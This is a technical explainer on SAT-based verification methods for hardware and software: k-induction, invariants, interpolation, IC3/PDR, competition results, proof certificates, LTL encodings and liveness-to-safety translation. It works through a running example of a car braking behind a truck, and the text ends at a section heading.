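Induction can sometimes prove a property without searching every reachable state. Suppose a program counts from 0 to n, returns to 0 and repeats, and the property is that the count never exceeds n. The program's radius is n, so if n is a million, the threshold is a million steps. Induction needs only two short checks, whatever the value of n. First, the count starts at 0, which does not exceed n. Second, if the count does not exceed n now, it will not exceed n after the next step, because it either returns to 0 or was below n and rises by 1.

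For a SAT solver, the two checks are the formulas

I(s₀) ∧ bad(s₀) and ¬bad(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ bad(s₁).

If both are unsatisfiable, the system starts safe and no step leads from a safe state to a bad one. The property is then an inductive invariant. The right-hand formula does not mention the initial states, so it covers every safe state, including any the system can never reach. This makes the check short, but it also means the check can fail for a safe system. For the repaired car, the solver returns (1,3), where the car is one unit from the truck at full speed. The next state is (−2,2), a crash. The car can never be in (1,3), but the formula does not exclude it.

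In *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (2000), Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck dealt with this by assuming more than one safe state. According to Sheeran's lecture slides, *SAT-based verification*, Stålmarck thought of the basic method during a talk by Koen Claessen on inductive proofs about circuits. The method, now called k-induction, has two parts.

The base case is an ordinary bounded check up to step k − 1, which covers the first k states.

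The inductive step looks for k safe states in a row, starting anywhere, that lead to a bad one:

T(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬bad(s₀) ∧ ... ∧ ¬bad(sₖ₋₁) ∧ bad(sₖ).

If the formulas for the base case and the inductive step are both unsatisfiable, the model is safe. If some run did reach a bad state, at least k safe states would come before the first bad one, because the base case rules out a bad state any earlier. The last k of those safe states, followed by that bad state, would then satisfy the formula for the inductive step, which has no solution.

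With k = 1, this is ordinary induction. (Sheeran and colleagues call that "depth 0", so their depths are one lower than the values of k used here.) A larger k makes the inductive step easier to prove, because the solver has to find a longer path to the bad state to refute it, and many unreachable states have no long path leading to them.

### Proving the repaired car safe

Before trying larger values of k, the engineer can prove by ordinary induction that the gap never exceeds 10 and the car's speed never exceeds 3. Both limits hold at the start, and neither number can increase. The solver may then assume these limits in every state. The table shows the solver's result for each k.

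| k | Safe states in a row | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,3) | (−2,2) |
| 2 | (4,3), (1,2) | (−1,1) |
| 3 | (6,3), (3,2), (1,1) | (0,0) |
| 4 | (9,3), (6,3), (3,2), (1,1) | (0,0) |
| 5 | none | |

To extend the path for k = 4 backward, the solver would need a state that leads to (9,3). The only candidate is (12,3), which exceeds the limit on the gap. No other path to a crash has even four safe states, so the inductive step succeeds at k = 5. The base case for k = 5 covers steps 0 to 4, which the bounded check has already shown to be safe, so the proof is complete.

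For this car, k-induction needs k = 4, the same as the completeness threshold. That value depends on the limit on the gap. If the gap were limited only by the five bits that store it, it could be as large as 15, and the path could begin (15,3), (12,3), (9,3). The proof would then need k = 7. If the gap could be any whole number, the path could start from an arbitrarily large gap, and no k would be enough.

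The path for k = 4 also points to a weakness in the controller. If the car starts at a gap of 9 with speed 3, the state (9,3) is reachable and the car hits the truck after four steps. It also crashes if it starts at a gap of 8, passing through (8,3), (5,3), (2,2) and (0,1). The car needs 6 units to stop and must end up at least 1 unit from the truck, so it must start braking at a gap of 7 or more. But it reads the gap only once per step, and moves 3 units between readings. From 10, the first reading of 7 or less happens to be exactly 7. From 9 it is 6 and from 8 it is 5, which are both too late.

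The proof is correct, but it covers only a car that starts at a gap of 10 with speed 3. If real cars can start elsewhere, the condition I has to include those states, and then the base case finds the crash. A controller that brakes at 9 or less would work from every starting gap of 7 or more, since a car at speed 3 that is still 10 or more units away will be at least 7 away at its next reading.

### Why the states must differ

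As described so far, k-induction can run forever even on a small, safe model. TU Graz's *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* shows this with a three-state machine. State 1 is the initial state and leads only back to itself. State 2 is safe but unreachable, and it leads to itself and to state 3, which is bad. The machine is safe because it never leaves state 1. But for any k, the solver can find a path that stays in state 2 for k steps and then moves to state 3, so the inductive step always fails.

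Sheeran and colleagues therefore added the condition that all states on the path must differ. State 2 can then appear only once, and since no other state leads to it, the inductive step succeeds at k = 2. The proof remains valid because any run to a bad state can be shortened until no state repeats, by cutting out the steps between visits to the same state.

The condition also makes the method complete for finite models, so it always reaches an answer given enough time and memory. If the model is unsafe, the base case finds a counterexample once k is large enough. If it is safe, the inductive step succeeds by the time k exceeds the number of safe states, because no path can then contain k different safe states. The car with an unlimited gap has infinitely many states, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

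The algorithm of Sheeran and colleagues also stops if every run of the current length from an initial state repeats a state, which is the test for the recurrence radius. It searches forward from the initial states and backward from the bad ones, and ends when either search runs out of paths without repeated states. Both searches can still take exponentially many steps. Requiring shortest paths instead could end them much sooner, but the formulas would again need quantifiers.

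### Experience with circuits

Sheeran and colleagues tested the method at Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips. Xilinx sold ready-made circuit blocks, each with a separately written description of what it should do. The property to check was that a block and its description always give the same output. Software could generate this property automatically, so the engineers did not have to write any logic. The checks ran on Lucifer, a program from Stålmarck's company.

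| Circuit | k needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit counter, counting up | 1 | 1 s |
| 64-bit counter, up or down | 1 | 75 s |
| 11-bit counter that can load a new value | 1 | 2,938 s |
| 11-bit counter, output delayed by 1 stage | 3 | 46 s |
| 11-bit counter, output delayed by 2 stages | 7 | 283 s |
| 11-bit counter, output delayed by 3 stages | 11 | 526 s |
| 1,000-bit Johnson counter | 3 | 44 s |

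The proof for the 64-bit counter took one second, whereas a bounded check could not cover the counter in centuries. A Johnson counter changes one bit at each step, and with 1,000 bits it cycles through 2,000 of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Covering those 2,000 states from one starting state takes 1,999 steps, but k = 3 was enough for the proof. A small k did not guarantee a fast check. Checking the 11-bit counter that can load a new value took 49 minutes, even though it needed only ordinary induction.

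Low values of k were enough for most of the circuits, which surprised Sheeran and colleagues. But the circuits were small building blocks, and they had not yet compared the method with BDD-based checkers. They expected some systems to need a k too large to handle.

They also found that failed attempts at the inductive step took much longer than the final successful one, so raising k one step at a time was slow. They preferred to start at a higher k, such as the length of the longest chain of memory elements in the circuit. Een and Sörensson (2003), in *Temporal Induction by Incremental SAT Solving*, instead changed the solver to make repeated attempts faster. The formulas for k and k + 1 are largely the same, and a small modification lets a solver work through the series efficiently rather than treat each formula as a new problem. Engineers later also used k-induction on C programs and neural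 networks.

### Adding invariants

Instead of raising k, an engineer can add invariants that exclude the unreachable states that make the inductive step fail. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* notes that the solver's failed attempts help the designer choose new invariants. Gadelha, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) describe the same use of invariants for programs in *Beyond k-induction*.

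The attempts on the repaired car include the states (1,3), (4,3), (6,3) and (9,3), but the car never has these gaps at full speed. This suggests the invariant that the gap is 10 or 7 whenever the speed is 3. Ordinary induction proves it, because the car starts at (10,3), moves to (7,3) and then brakes, and a slower car never returns to speed 3. With this invariant assumed, the longest remaining path to a crash is (3,2), (1,1), (0,0). This path has only two safe states, so k = 3 is enough.

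Two more invariants shorten the proof. The first is that the gap is at least 4 at speed 2. This follows by ordinary induction from the fact about speed 3, because a car can slow down to speed 2 only from (7,3), which puts it at (4,2). The only path left is (1,1), (0,0), so k = 2 is enough. The second is that the gap is at least 2 at speed 1, which follows in the same way. No safe state that satisfies all three conditions leads to a crash, so k = 1 is enough.

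*Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) studies incremental proofs of this kind, in which each proved invariant becomes an assumption for the next. Such a proof can always be converted into a single inductive invariant. For the car, that invariant consists of the three conditions and the requirement that the gap be positive.

These invariants hold only for the assumed starting state. A car that starts at a gap of 9 breaks the condition on speed 3 immediately. A more natural invariant for the controller that brakes at 9 or less is that the gap is always greater than the car's stopping distance, which is 6, 3, 1 or 0 units at speeds 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by its current speed, so the gap stays larger. If it does not brake, the gap is at least 10 and will still be at least 7 after the step. This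 proves the car safe from any gap and speed at which it could still stop in time. The same condition is not inductive for the controller that brakes at 7, because (9,3) satisfies it but the next state, (6,3), does not.

Finding invariants like these for a real circuit usually takes an experienced engineer. In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) used language models from OpenAI and Anthropic instead. A model received the source code of a circuit and a property, and proposed invariants. A checker discarded those that failed within 30 steps and used ordinary induction to test whether the rest were enough to prove the property. If not, the model was told which of its proposals had held and tried again, for up to seven rounds. A wrong proposal could waste time but not lead to a false proof, because the checker accepted only invariants that passed the induction test.

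At least one of six language models succeeded on 98 of the 109 tasks, and the best single model on 94. The success rate was 84 percent after excluding tasks that had served as worked examples in the prompts and variants of those tasks. Peled and colleagues also selected 31 tasks that at least one of three leading model checkers could not prove within ten minutes. The language models solved 27 of them within an hour. Together, the three checkers proved 30 in the same time, so the language models were not ahead of the existing tools as a group. The language models solved the remaining task in 29 seconds. The circuits were mid-sized, open-source designs and may not represent those in industry. Interpolation and IC3, two methods that came after k-induction, construct invariants from the solver's own answers, so they need no proposals from a person or a language model.

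## Proof by interpolation and by IC3

When a bounded check finds no fault, many SAT solvers can produce a proof that the formula has no solution. The proof covers only runs up to the bound, but it also contains information about why those runs are safe. *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking* (McMillan, 2003) used this information to build an inductive invariant. IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, builds its invariant from many small queries about single steps and never unrolls the system.

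### What an interpolant is

Suppose two formulas, A and B, cannot both be true. An interpolant is a third formula, P, that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both A and B. William Craig's interpolation theorem of 1957 guarantees that such a formula exists.

The four clauses that illustrated unsatisfiability at the start also give a small example of an interpolant. Let A be (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), and let B be (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z). The only shared variable is y, and y is an interpolant because A implies y and B implies ¬y.

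A program can compute the interpolant from the solver's proof. Each step of the proof combines two clauses and eliminates one variable. The two clauses of A give y, the two clauses of B give ¬y, and these results contradict each other. The program repeats these steps after replacing each clause of A with the part that uses shared variables and each clause of B with "true". When a step eliminates a variable that occurs only in A, the program joins the two formulas with "or". Otherwise it joins them with "and". In this example, A gives "y or y", B gives "true and true", and the last step gives "y and true", which is y. The computation takes time proportional to the length of the proof, but the proof can be exponentially long.

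### Growing an invariant from interpolants

To use this on a transition system, McMillan splits the unrolled formula after its first step:

A = I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁)

B = T(s₁, s₂) ∧ ... ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₁) ∨ ... ∨ bad(sₖ)).

The two parts share only the variables of s₁, so the interpolant P is a condition on a single state. Since A implies P, every state the system can reach in one step satisfies P. Other states may satisfy it too, so P is an over-approximation. Since P contradicts B, no state that satisfies P is bad or can reach a bad state within k − 1 further steps.

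The program then replaces I with P and solves the formula again. If it is still unsatisfiable, the new interpolant covers every state reachable in two steps. The program repeats this and collects the interpolants until a new one adds no states to the collection. The collection, including the initial states, is then an inductive invariant, because each interpolant contains all successors of the set before it and the last one lies inside the collection, so no step leaves the collection.

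The repaired car, which starts at a gap of 10 with speed 3 and brakes at a gap of 7 or less, shows how this works. With k = 3, an interpolant must exclude every state from which the car crashes within two steps. The solver might return these:

| Round | Starting states | States one step later | Interpolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10,3) | (7,3) | the gap is 7 |
| 2 | the gap is 7 | (4,2), (5,1), (6,0), (7,0) | the speed is at most 2 and the gap exceeds the stopping distance |
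| 3 | interpolant from round 2 | all satisfy the same condition | same as in round 2 |

Round 3 adds no new states, so the car is safe. The first interpolant includes (7,0), a state the car never enters, but the proof still holds because a car in that state would also be safe.

In round 1 the solver could also have returned "the gap is at least 6". This condition includes (7,3) and excludes every state from which the car crashes within two steps. But it also admits (6,3), from which the car crashes in three steps, through (3,2) and (1,1) to (0,0). The formula in round 2 is then satisfiable, but this is not a counterexample, because the real car never reaches (6,3) and only the coarse approximation admits it. A satisfiable formula shows a real fault only in round 1, which starts from the real initial states. If the formula is satisfiable in a later round, the program raises k and starts again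 from the initial states, discarding the approximation rather than correcting it, as Madhukar (2023) points out in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking*.

A larger k forces the interpolants to exclude more states. If the gap can never exceed 15, the slowest crash starts at (15,3) and takes six steps. From k = 7 on, no interpolant can contain a state that leads to a crash, so the program no longer has to start over. In general, this is guaranteed once k exceeds the largest distance from any state that can reach a bad state to the nearest bad state. For the 20-bit register with a recurrence diameter of over a million, this distance is 1. McMillan found that the method often finished with a much smaller k than the guarantee requires.

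How quickly interpolation finishes depends on which interpolants the solver returns. In *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited*, Beyer, Lee and Wendler (2025) describe a program that sets x to 0, adds 2 any number of times, and has a fault if x is ever odd. The interpolant "x is even" proves the program safe in two rounds. But "x = 2" is also a valid interpolant, and the solver may then return "x = 4", "x = 6" and so on forever. They often avoided this by swapping A and B, asking for an interpolant and negating the result. The solver then works backward from the fault, and its answer is more likely to be relevant to the property.

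McMillan tested his method on 20 true properties of a Sun processor, with about 50 to 350 state variables each. He made the problems harder by adding a neighboring unit and removing hints that engineers had written for an earlier proof. A BDD-based checker, given 30 minutes per property, proved none of them. Interpolation proved 19, and a rival method that used SAT to simplify the circuit before a BDD search proved 18. Interpolation was faster on 16 and the rival on three, although for his own method McMillan counted only the time spent in the SAT solver. On a set of problems from an IBM processor, many of which had real faults, the rival did better overall because its BDD search quickly found the depth of a fault, while interpolation had to work through every depth in turn.

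### Frames and blocked states in IC3

Interpolation still needs an unrolled formula, which grows with k. Bradley's *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* presents a method that avoids this formula. He called his program IC3, and many researchers call the method property-directed reachability (PDR).

IC3 maintains a series of conditions F₀, F₁, ..., Fₖ, called frames. F₀ describes exactly the initial states. Each later frame Fᵢ includes every state reachable in at most i steps, and usually many others. No frame contains a bad state, each frame lies inside the next, and every step from a state in Fᵢ leads to a state in Fᵢ₊₁.

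Take the car with the better controller, which brakes at a gap of 9 or less, and let it start at (10,3). IC3 first checks that neither this state nor its successor is bad. It then sets F₁ to the property itself, "the gap is positive", and asks whether some state in F₁ has a bad successor:

F₁(s) ∧ T(s, t) ∧ bad(t).

The solver returns (1,1), which leads to (0,0). IC3 checks whether any state in F₀ leads to (1,1). None does, because the only successor of (10,3) is (7,3). IC3 can therefore block (1,1), which means removing it from F₁.

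Blocking one state at a time would take far too long, so IC3 generalizes. With two bits for the speed and five for the gap, the clause that forbids exactly (1,1) has seven parts, one for each bit. Deleting a part doubles the number of states that the clause forbids. IC3 keeps deleting parts while the shorter clause c passes two tests, which the lecture slides *Understanding IC3* call initiation and consecution. Initiation requires every initial state to satisfy c. Consecution requires that no step lead from a state that satisfies both c and the previous frame to a state that violates c. In a system with 100 bits, a clause with three parts forbids 2⁹⁷ states.

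An SMT solver can use comparisons instead of bits. The blocked state (1,1) might then give the clause "the speed is not 1, or the gap is at least 2". Two other states with bad successors, (2,2) and (3,3), might give "the speed is not 2, or the gap is at least 4" and "the speed is not 3, or the gap is at least 7". Both (10,3) and (7,3) satisfy all three clauses.

No state left in F₁ has a bad successor, so IC3 adds a frame F₂, which again starts as "the gap is positive". It then copies into F₂ each clause of F₁ that still holds after every step from F₁. All three clauses do, so F₁ and F₂ are now the same set. Every step from F₁ therefore stays in F₁, which makes F₁ an inductive invariant. Its clauses together require the gap to exceed the stopping distance. An engineer had to think of this invariant for k-induction, but IC3 builds it from three failed attempts at a proof.

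IC3 needs more steps for the controller that brakes at 7. The clause on speed 3 does not carry over to F₂, because (8,3) leads to (5,3). In F₃, the solver may then find (2,2), one step before a crash. F₂ contains its predecessor (5,3), and F₁ contains (8,3), the predecessor of (5,3). IC3 follows this chain backward. No initial state leads to (8,3), so IC3 blocks (8,3), then (5,3), then (2,2), and generalizes each time. If the car could start at (8,3), the chain would be a real counterexample.

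In a finite model, the search always ends, given enough time and memory. Either a chain reaches an initial state, or two neighboring frames become equal, because the frames grow and there are only finitely many states to add. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* also describes two later algorithms, FAIR and IICTL, that extend these ideas to broader classes of temporal properties, including liveness.

IC3 differs from bounded model checking mainly in the size of its formulas. The deepest fault in the Alpha processor study lay 144 steps from the start, in a model of about 600 latches. The unrolled formula for that fault has 145 copies of the state, or about 87,000 state variables. An IC3 query has two copies, or about 1,200 variables, whatever the depth. However, IC3 can need many queries, because it may have to block a great many states before two frames coincide.

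### Results on programs and circuits

IC3 did well on circuits from early on, but its results on software are weaker. Beyer and Dangl (2019), in *Software Verification with PDR*, built a version for C programs and ran it on 5,591 verification tasks, 1,457 of which had a known fault. Each run was limited to 15 minutes of processor time. IC3 proved 832 programs correct and found 255 faults, while plain k-induction in the same software framework proved 1,239 correct and found 836 faults. Another tool, VVT, found 215 faults with IC3 alone and 311 when it ran bounded model checking alongside, but its false alarms rose from 14 to 22.

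Beyer and Dangl then tried a similar search as a source of invariants for k-induction. Of the 2,893 correct programs that k-induction had failed to prove without help, the IC3-style search led to proofs for 449. A simpler analysis, which tracks facts such as the range of each variable, led to proofs for 1,117, and using both led to 1,119. Most of the programs proved evidently needed only simple invariants, which the simpler analysis found sooner. The IC3-style search did better on seven small programs written to show how the methods differ. It proved all of them, each in under five seconds, while the simpler analysis proved four.

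In 2025, Beyer and colleagues added interpolation to the comparison, using 6,024 tasks with 1,793 known faults. They ran every method in the same framework with the same SMT solver, so differences between tools do not distort the results.

| Method | Faults found | Programs proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 1,177 | 1,211 |
| k-induction with added invariants | 999 | 2,158 |
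| Interpolation | 895 | 1,871 |
| IC3 | 463 | 1,136 |

Bounded model checking found the most faults, more than twice as many as IC3. It even proved slightly more programs correct than interpolation, which came second, because unrolling is a full proof when every loop ends within the bound. McMillan had published interpolation for circuits about two decades earlier. However, the low numbers for IC3 come from one particular adaptation to C. Adapting IC3 is difficult because the original algorithm works on bits and a single transition relation, and a version for programs must handle large numbers and track the position in the code.

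For circuits, the best evidence comes from the Hardware Model Checking Competition, which began in 2007. The latest results are from October 2025. The host conference's proceedings, *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, edited by Dutertre and Könighofer (2026), contain no report on a newer edition. According to Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, each checker had one hour per problem on a machine with 16 cores. The organizers had removed problems that every participant could solve within ten seconds.

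The checker rIC3, which is built around IC3, won the main track for safety properties of circuits by solving 274 of 330 problems. It proved the property in 175 and found a fault in 99. The organizers also ran the 2020 version of Super-prove, an earlier winner, which solved 255, so progress on these problems over five years was modest.

A separate track used circuits described in terms of whole numbers and arrays, such as blocks of memory, instead of single bits. It included BtorMC, which HWMCC (2025), the competition's website, describes as a simple bounded model checker. On 310 problems, the winner, Pono, found 55 faults, BtorMC found 53, and another competitor, AVR, found 45. But Pono completed 110 proofs, and BtorMC only 13. BtorMC used about as much processor time as clock time, so it ran on a single core, while Pono used about eleven.

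On problems without arrays, BtorMC did less well, finding 70 faults to rIC3's 97. But rIC3 used about 15 cores, so this comparison does not show which search is faster on equal hardware. A bounded search has the advantage of needing only one bad run and spending no time generalizing blocked states. If the circuit is safe, however, generalizing them leads to a proof, so engineers often run both kinds of search in parallel.

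### Certificates

Modern model checkers are complicated programs and can contain mistakes. HWMCC (2024) records that one checker, SuperCAR, gave inconsistent verdicts in some cases. A reported fault is easy to verify by replaying the run in a simulator to see whether it reaches a bad state. A proof needs a certificate, which is evidence that a separate, simpler program can check.

An inductive invariant can serve as that evidence. For the car that brakes at 9, the certificate is the condition "the gap exceeds the stopping distance". An independent checker can use three short SAT or SMT queries to confirm that the condition holds at the start, that every step preserves it and that no bad state satisfies it. The car is then safe, regardless of how the invariant was found. Both IC3 and interpolation end with such an invariant, so they produce most of the certificate as a by-product.

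Real checkers often simplify or transform a circuit first, so their invariant may concern the transformed version. The competition therefore uses a more general format, which Biere, Froleyks and Preiner describe in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025). The certificate is a circuit that must have an inductive property and must simulate the original circuit, so that a proof about the new circuit also covers the old one. A program called Certifaiger checks both requirements with SAT solvers. A SAT solver could be wrong too, but it can produce a proof for another program to check. The main track of the annual SAT competition has required such proofs since 2016.

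In 2024, the Hardware Model Checking Competition began requiring certificates for proofs in its main circuit track. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* reports that the certificates were compact and took little extra time to check. The winner, rIC3, also beat the best earlier checker, which produced no certificates, so the leading tool remained competitive despite the requirement.

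In 2025, Certifaiger rejected 9 of 992 certificates for proofs about circuits, and the simulator rejected 23 of 833 reported faults. The organizers did not count answers whose evidence was rejected, although the verdicts may still have been correct. The model checker Avy lost 15 reported faults and 3 proofs this way, while all 274 of rIC3's answers passed. Checking all the evidence for the circuit tracks took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours for the model checking.

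## The Handbook of Satisfiability chapter

Armin Biere, one of the inventors of bounded model checking, wrote the chapter on it in the *Handbook of Satisfiability*, which he edited with three colleagues. It moved from chapter 14 in the first edition (2009) to chapter 18 in the second (2021) because the editors added four chapters before it. One of these covers the proofs that let a second program check a solver's answer of "unsatisfiable".

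The 2009 version begins with model checking and the bounded semantics, then explains how to turn a model and a property into a propositional formula. About half of its 17 pages of text deal with proof: completeness, induction, interpolation and the strengthening of invariants. But Biere's abstract, which is the same in both editions, says the technique is mainly used in practice for falsification, meaning that engineers use it to find violations. Methods such as k-induction and interpolation extend it to proof. Biere and Daniel Kröning (2018), in the *Handbook of Model Checking*, report that companies simply run a bounded check for a set time or up to a bound fixed in the verification plan.

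### Why the original translation grows quickly

For a safety property, the translation into a formula is short, because the solver only has to find a bad state at some step. Other temporal formulas need more work. The formula p U q, read "p until q", holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. Let p mean "shuttle B's warning light is on" and q mean "B is on the bridge". On a run of three steps without a loop, p U q holds at step 0 if

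q₀ ∨ (p₀ ∧ q₁) ∨ (p₀ ∧ p₁ ∧ q₂) ∨ (p₀ ∧ p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ q₃).

This formula mentions variables ten times. For a run of 100 steps, the count is 5,151.

The longer formula G(r → (p U q)) means that whenever B requests the bridge (r), B's light stays on until B gets there. The value of p U q matters at every step, since B may make a request at any of them. The value also depends on where the run loops back, because the run continues from there after its last step. The 1999 translation therefore had a separate version of p U q for each step and each possible start of the loop. There are about k² versions, each with up to about k² parts, so the total grows like k⁴.

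Writing identical parts only once reduces this to k³, according to *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, which Biere published with Heljanko, Junttila, Latvala and Schuppan in 2006. Katoen, whose lecture draws on Biere's handbook chapter, also describes the growth as at least cubic. If a formula contains only "always" and "eventually", further simplification can make its size proportional to k. For the formula about the warning light, this kind of simplification cannot reduce the size below k².

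### Sharing values and choosing one loop

The 2006 encoding gives p U q a single value uᵢ at each step i and computes it from the value at the next step:

uᵢ = qᵢ ∨ (pᵢ ∧ uᵢ₊₁).

The formula p U q holds now if q is true now, or if p is true now and p U q holds at the next step. This rule has the same length at every step, however long the run is.

The difficulty comes at step k, where there is no next step in the formula. If the run continues from step j, uₖ₊₁ should equal uⱼ. But uⱼ depends on uⱼ₊₁, and so on up to uₖ, so the definition is circular and can have a wrong solution. The repaired car shows the problem. To find a crash, the solver looks for a run on which "bad" eventually holds. The car ends up parked at (1,0), which is followed by (1,0) again. If f stands for "a bad state eventually occurs", the rule for the parked car is

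f = bad ∨ f.

The state is not bad, but setting f to true still satisfies the equation, so the solver would report that a parked car crashes. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* notes that Biere and colleagues suggested this shortcut in their 2003 survey. It works for "always" but not for "eventually" or "until".

The remedy is a second set of values, h, which follow the loop only once. They treat p U q as false after step k:

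hₖ = qₖ, and hᵢ = qᵢ ∨ (pᵢ ∧ hᵢ₊₁) for earlier steps.

These rules are not circular. At the start of the loop, hⱼ is also the correct value of p U q, because if q does not occur in one pass through the loop, it will not occur in any later pass. The rule for the last step can therefore use hⱼ instead of uⱼ. For the parked car, hⱼ is false, so f is false and the false alarm disappears.

The solver also has to choose j. The encoding has one variable lⱼ for each possible start of the loop and allows at most one of them to be true. If lⱼ is true, state k must equal state j − 1, so the run continues with state j. (The 1999 version required only a transition from the last state back to the loop, so the same loop now takes one more step.) The complete rule for the last step is

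uₖ = qₖ ∨ (pₖ ∧ ((l₁ ∧ h₁) ∨ ... ∨ (lₖ ∧ hₖ))).

If every lⱼ is false, the run has no loop and uₖ is qₖ. One formula covers every possible loop, whereas the original translation needed a separate version for each. The size of the whole formula is proportional to |I| + k·|T| + k·|ψ|, where ψ is the temporal formula. The run and the loop determine all the added values, so these values add no choices to the solver's search.

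The 2006 team built the encoding into the model checker NuSMV and tested it on models with complex specifications, where the choice of encoding matters most. They found it clearly better than the original encoding and its revisions, and a variant became part of NuSMV's standard distribution. Engineers mostly use bounded model checking for properties of the form "p always holds", which need neither the h values nor a loop.

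Requirements about the past may become true only after several passes through a loop. Suppose a counter runs through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then repeats 2, 3, 4, 5 forever. The statement "the counter is at 3, was at 4 earlier, and was at 5 before that" first becomes true at step 11, on the third pass through the loop, although the run already returns to an earlier state at step 6. The number of passes that matter depends on how deeply the formula nests its references to the past, which is two levels here. The encoding can therefore keep a separate set of formula values for each of the three passes without adding copies of T, and a run of six steps is enough. However, the size of the encoding can grow with the square of the formula's length.

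### Reusing learned clauses

The incremental solving that Een and Sörensson used for k-induction also speeds up ordinary bounded checks. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 adds one copy of T and replaces bad(s₃) with bad(s₄), so the solver can keep many of the clauses it has learned instead of deriving them again.

Take the car that may start at any gap from 8 to 15 and any speed from 0 to 3. While checking k = 3, the solver might learn the clause

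(¬v₃[1] ∨ v₀[1]),

which means that the car can be at speed 2 or 3 at step 3 only if it started at speed 2 or 3. This follows from the first three copies of T, so it is still true when the solver moves on to longer runs.

Learned clauses that depend on bad(s₃) can't safely be reused, because the next formula no longer requires step 3 to be bad. A common solution is to add a new variable a₃ and replace bad(s₃) with (¬a₃ ∨ bad(s₃)). For k = 3, the solver temporarily assumes that a₃ is true, which turns the requirement on. Any learned clause that depends on the requirement then contains ¬a₃. For k = 4, the program sets a₃ to false, which makes all those clauses true so that they have no further effect, and turns on a₄ instead. It can also add ¬bad(s₃) permanently, because the previous check proved that no run is in a bad state at step 3.

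Temporal formulas with loops are harder to handle this way because more of the formula refers to the last state, which changes with every k. The 2006 team rearranged their encoding to keep as many learned clauses as possible and found that this could make the procedure dramatically faster. They also added a test that lets the procedure stop with a proof. The test slowed the procedure, but it was still faster than the older encodings. BDD-based methods remained better at proving properties.

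### Turning liveness into safety

*Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) changes the model instead of the solver. It adds a memory that can hold one earlier state, and the model may save its current state there at some point in the run. If the model later returns to that state and the required event has never happened, the run violates the liveness property. A safety check can find this violation because it counts as an ordinary bad state.

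In the bridge example, the three reachable states are 00, 10 (A is on the bridge) and 01 (B is on the bridge), and the property is "B eventually crosses". The new model has the current state, the saved state and a flag that records whether B has been on the bridge in an earlier state. A state of the new model is bad if the current state equals the saved one and the flag is still "no".

| Step | Current state | Saved state | Has B crossed? |
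|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | none | no |
| 1 | 10 | 00 | no |
| 2 | 00 | 00 | no |

The model saves state 00 as it leaves step 0. At step 2 it is back in 00 and B has not crossed, so this state is bad because it closes a loop in which B waits forever.

Suppose new traffic rules make the shuttles take turns, so that 00 leads only to 10, 10 only to 01, and 01 only to 00. Any return to a saved state now passes through 01, so the flag is "yes" by the time the loop closes. No bad state is reachable, so the liveness property holds.

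The state that will recur is not known in advance, so a free input determines when the model saves a state, and the solver considers every possible choice. The model can save only once, since otherwise a later state could overwrite the start of the loop. Each fairness constraint adds a flag that records whether the loop has met it, and a state then counts as bad only if all these flags are set.

The saved copy roughly doubles the number of state variables, so the number of possible states grows with the square of the original number. The bridge goes from 3 states to 24 (3 current states × 4 possible memory contents × 2 flag values).

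Biere and colleagues tested the translation on FireWire, a standard for connecting computers and multimedia devices. When the connections change, the devices must elect a leader, and the test checked that they eventually do. With a BDD-based checker, the translated model took 3.5 to 6 times as long as a specialized liveness algorithm on the correct protocol, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as long on a faulty one, but its counterexamples were as short as possible. This was a demanding test because BDDs are sensitive to model size. In the 2006 experiments with SAT solvers, the translation was clearly faster than the original 1999 encoding but slightly less effective than the new linear one.

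The main benefit of the translation is that tools and methods built only for safety, such as interpolation, can also check liveness. Engineers can apply the translation by hand when using a commercial tool whose source code they cannot change. *Crediting where credit is due* (Cuoq, 2012) describes using essentially the same idea with Frama-C, a tool for analyzing C programs. Frama-C's value analysis, which is not a model checker, could then determine whether a liveness property of a particular program was true.

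Biere and Kröning also describe k-liveness, a later method that counts instead of saving a state. For the shuttles that take turns, it counts the steps before B first crosses. A limit of one step fails, because the run passes through both 00 and 10 before it reaches 01. A limit of two holds, and this safety property proves that B eventually crosses. The method did well in the 2012 Hardware Model Checking Competition, but it needs other techniques to find violations. Under the original bridge rules, A can make B wait for any number of steps, so every limit fails.

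### Circuits, programs and learned controllers

The 2018 chapter covers a wider range of systems than Biere's. It starts from the languages engineers write in, such as Verilog for circuits and C for programs, and explains how to turn them into formulas, including their arithmetic and memory. It also covers IC3, which appeared two years after the first edition of the *Handbook of Satisfiability*. The chapter shows how to combine a C program and a circuit in a single formula, which partly provides the joint models of hardware and software that Sifakis found missing in 2009.

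This breadth leaves less room for each method. Biere and Kröning refer readers to the 2006 paper on linear encodings for the translation of temporal formulas, and note that the *Handbook of Satisfiability* treats the shared material at greater length. Kröning wrote that handbook's separate chapter on software.

Neither chapter is meant to cover learned controllers. To check a car steered by a neural network, an engineer must also express the network's weights and activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions applied at each layer) as constraints for a solver, and model the environment, including the road, other traffic and the sensors that supply the network's inputs. Unrolling still works if the transition relation includes both the network and its environment, but each step adds another copy of the whole network to the formula.

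## Checking program code directly

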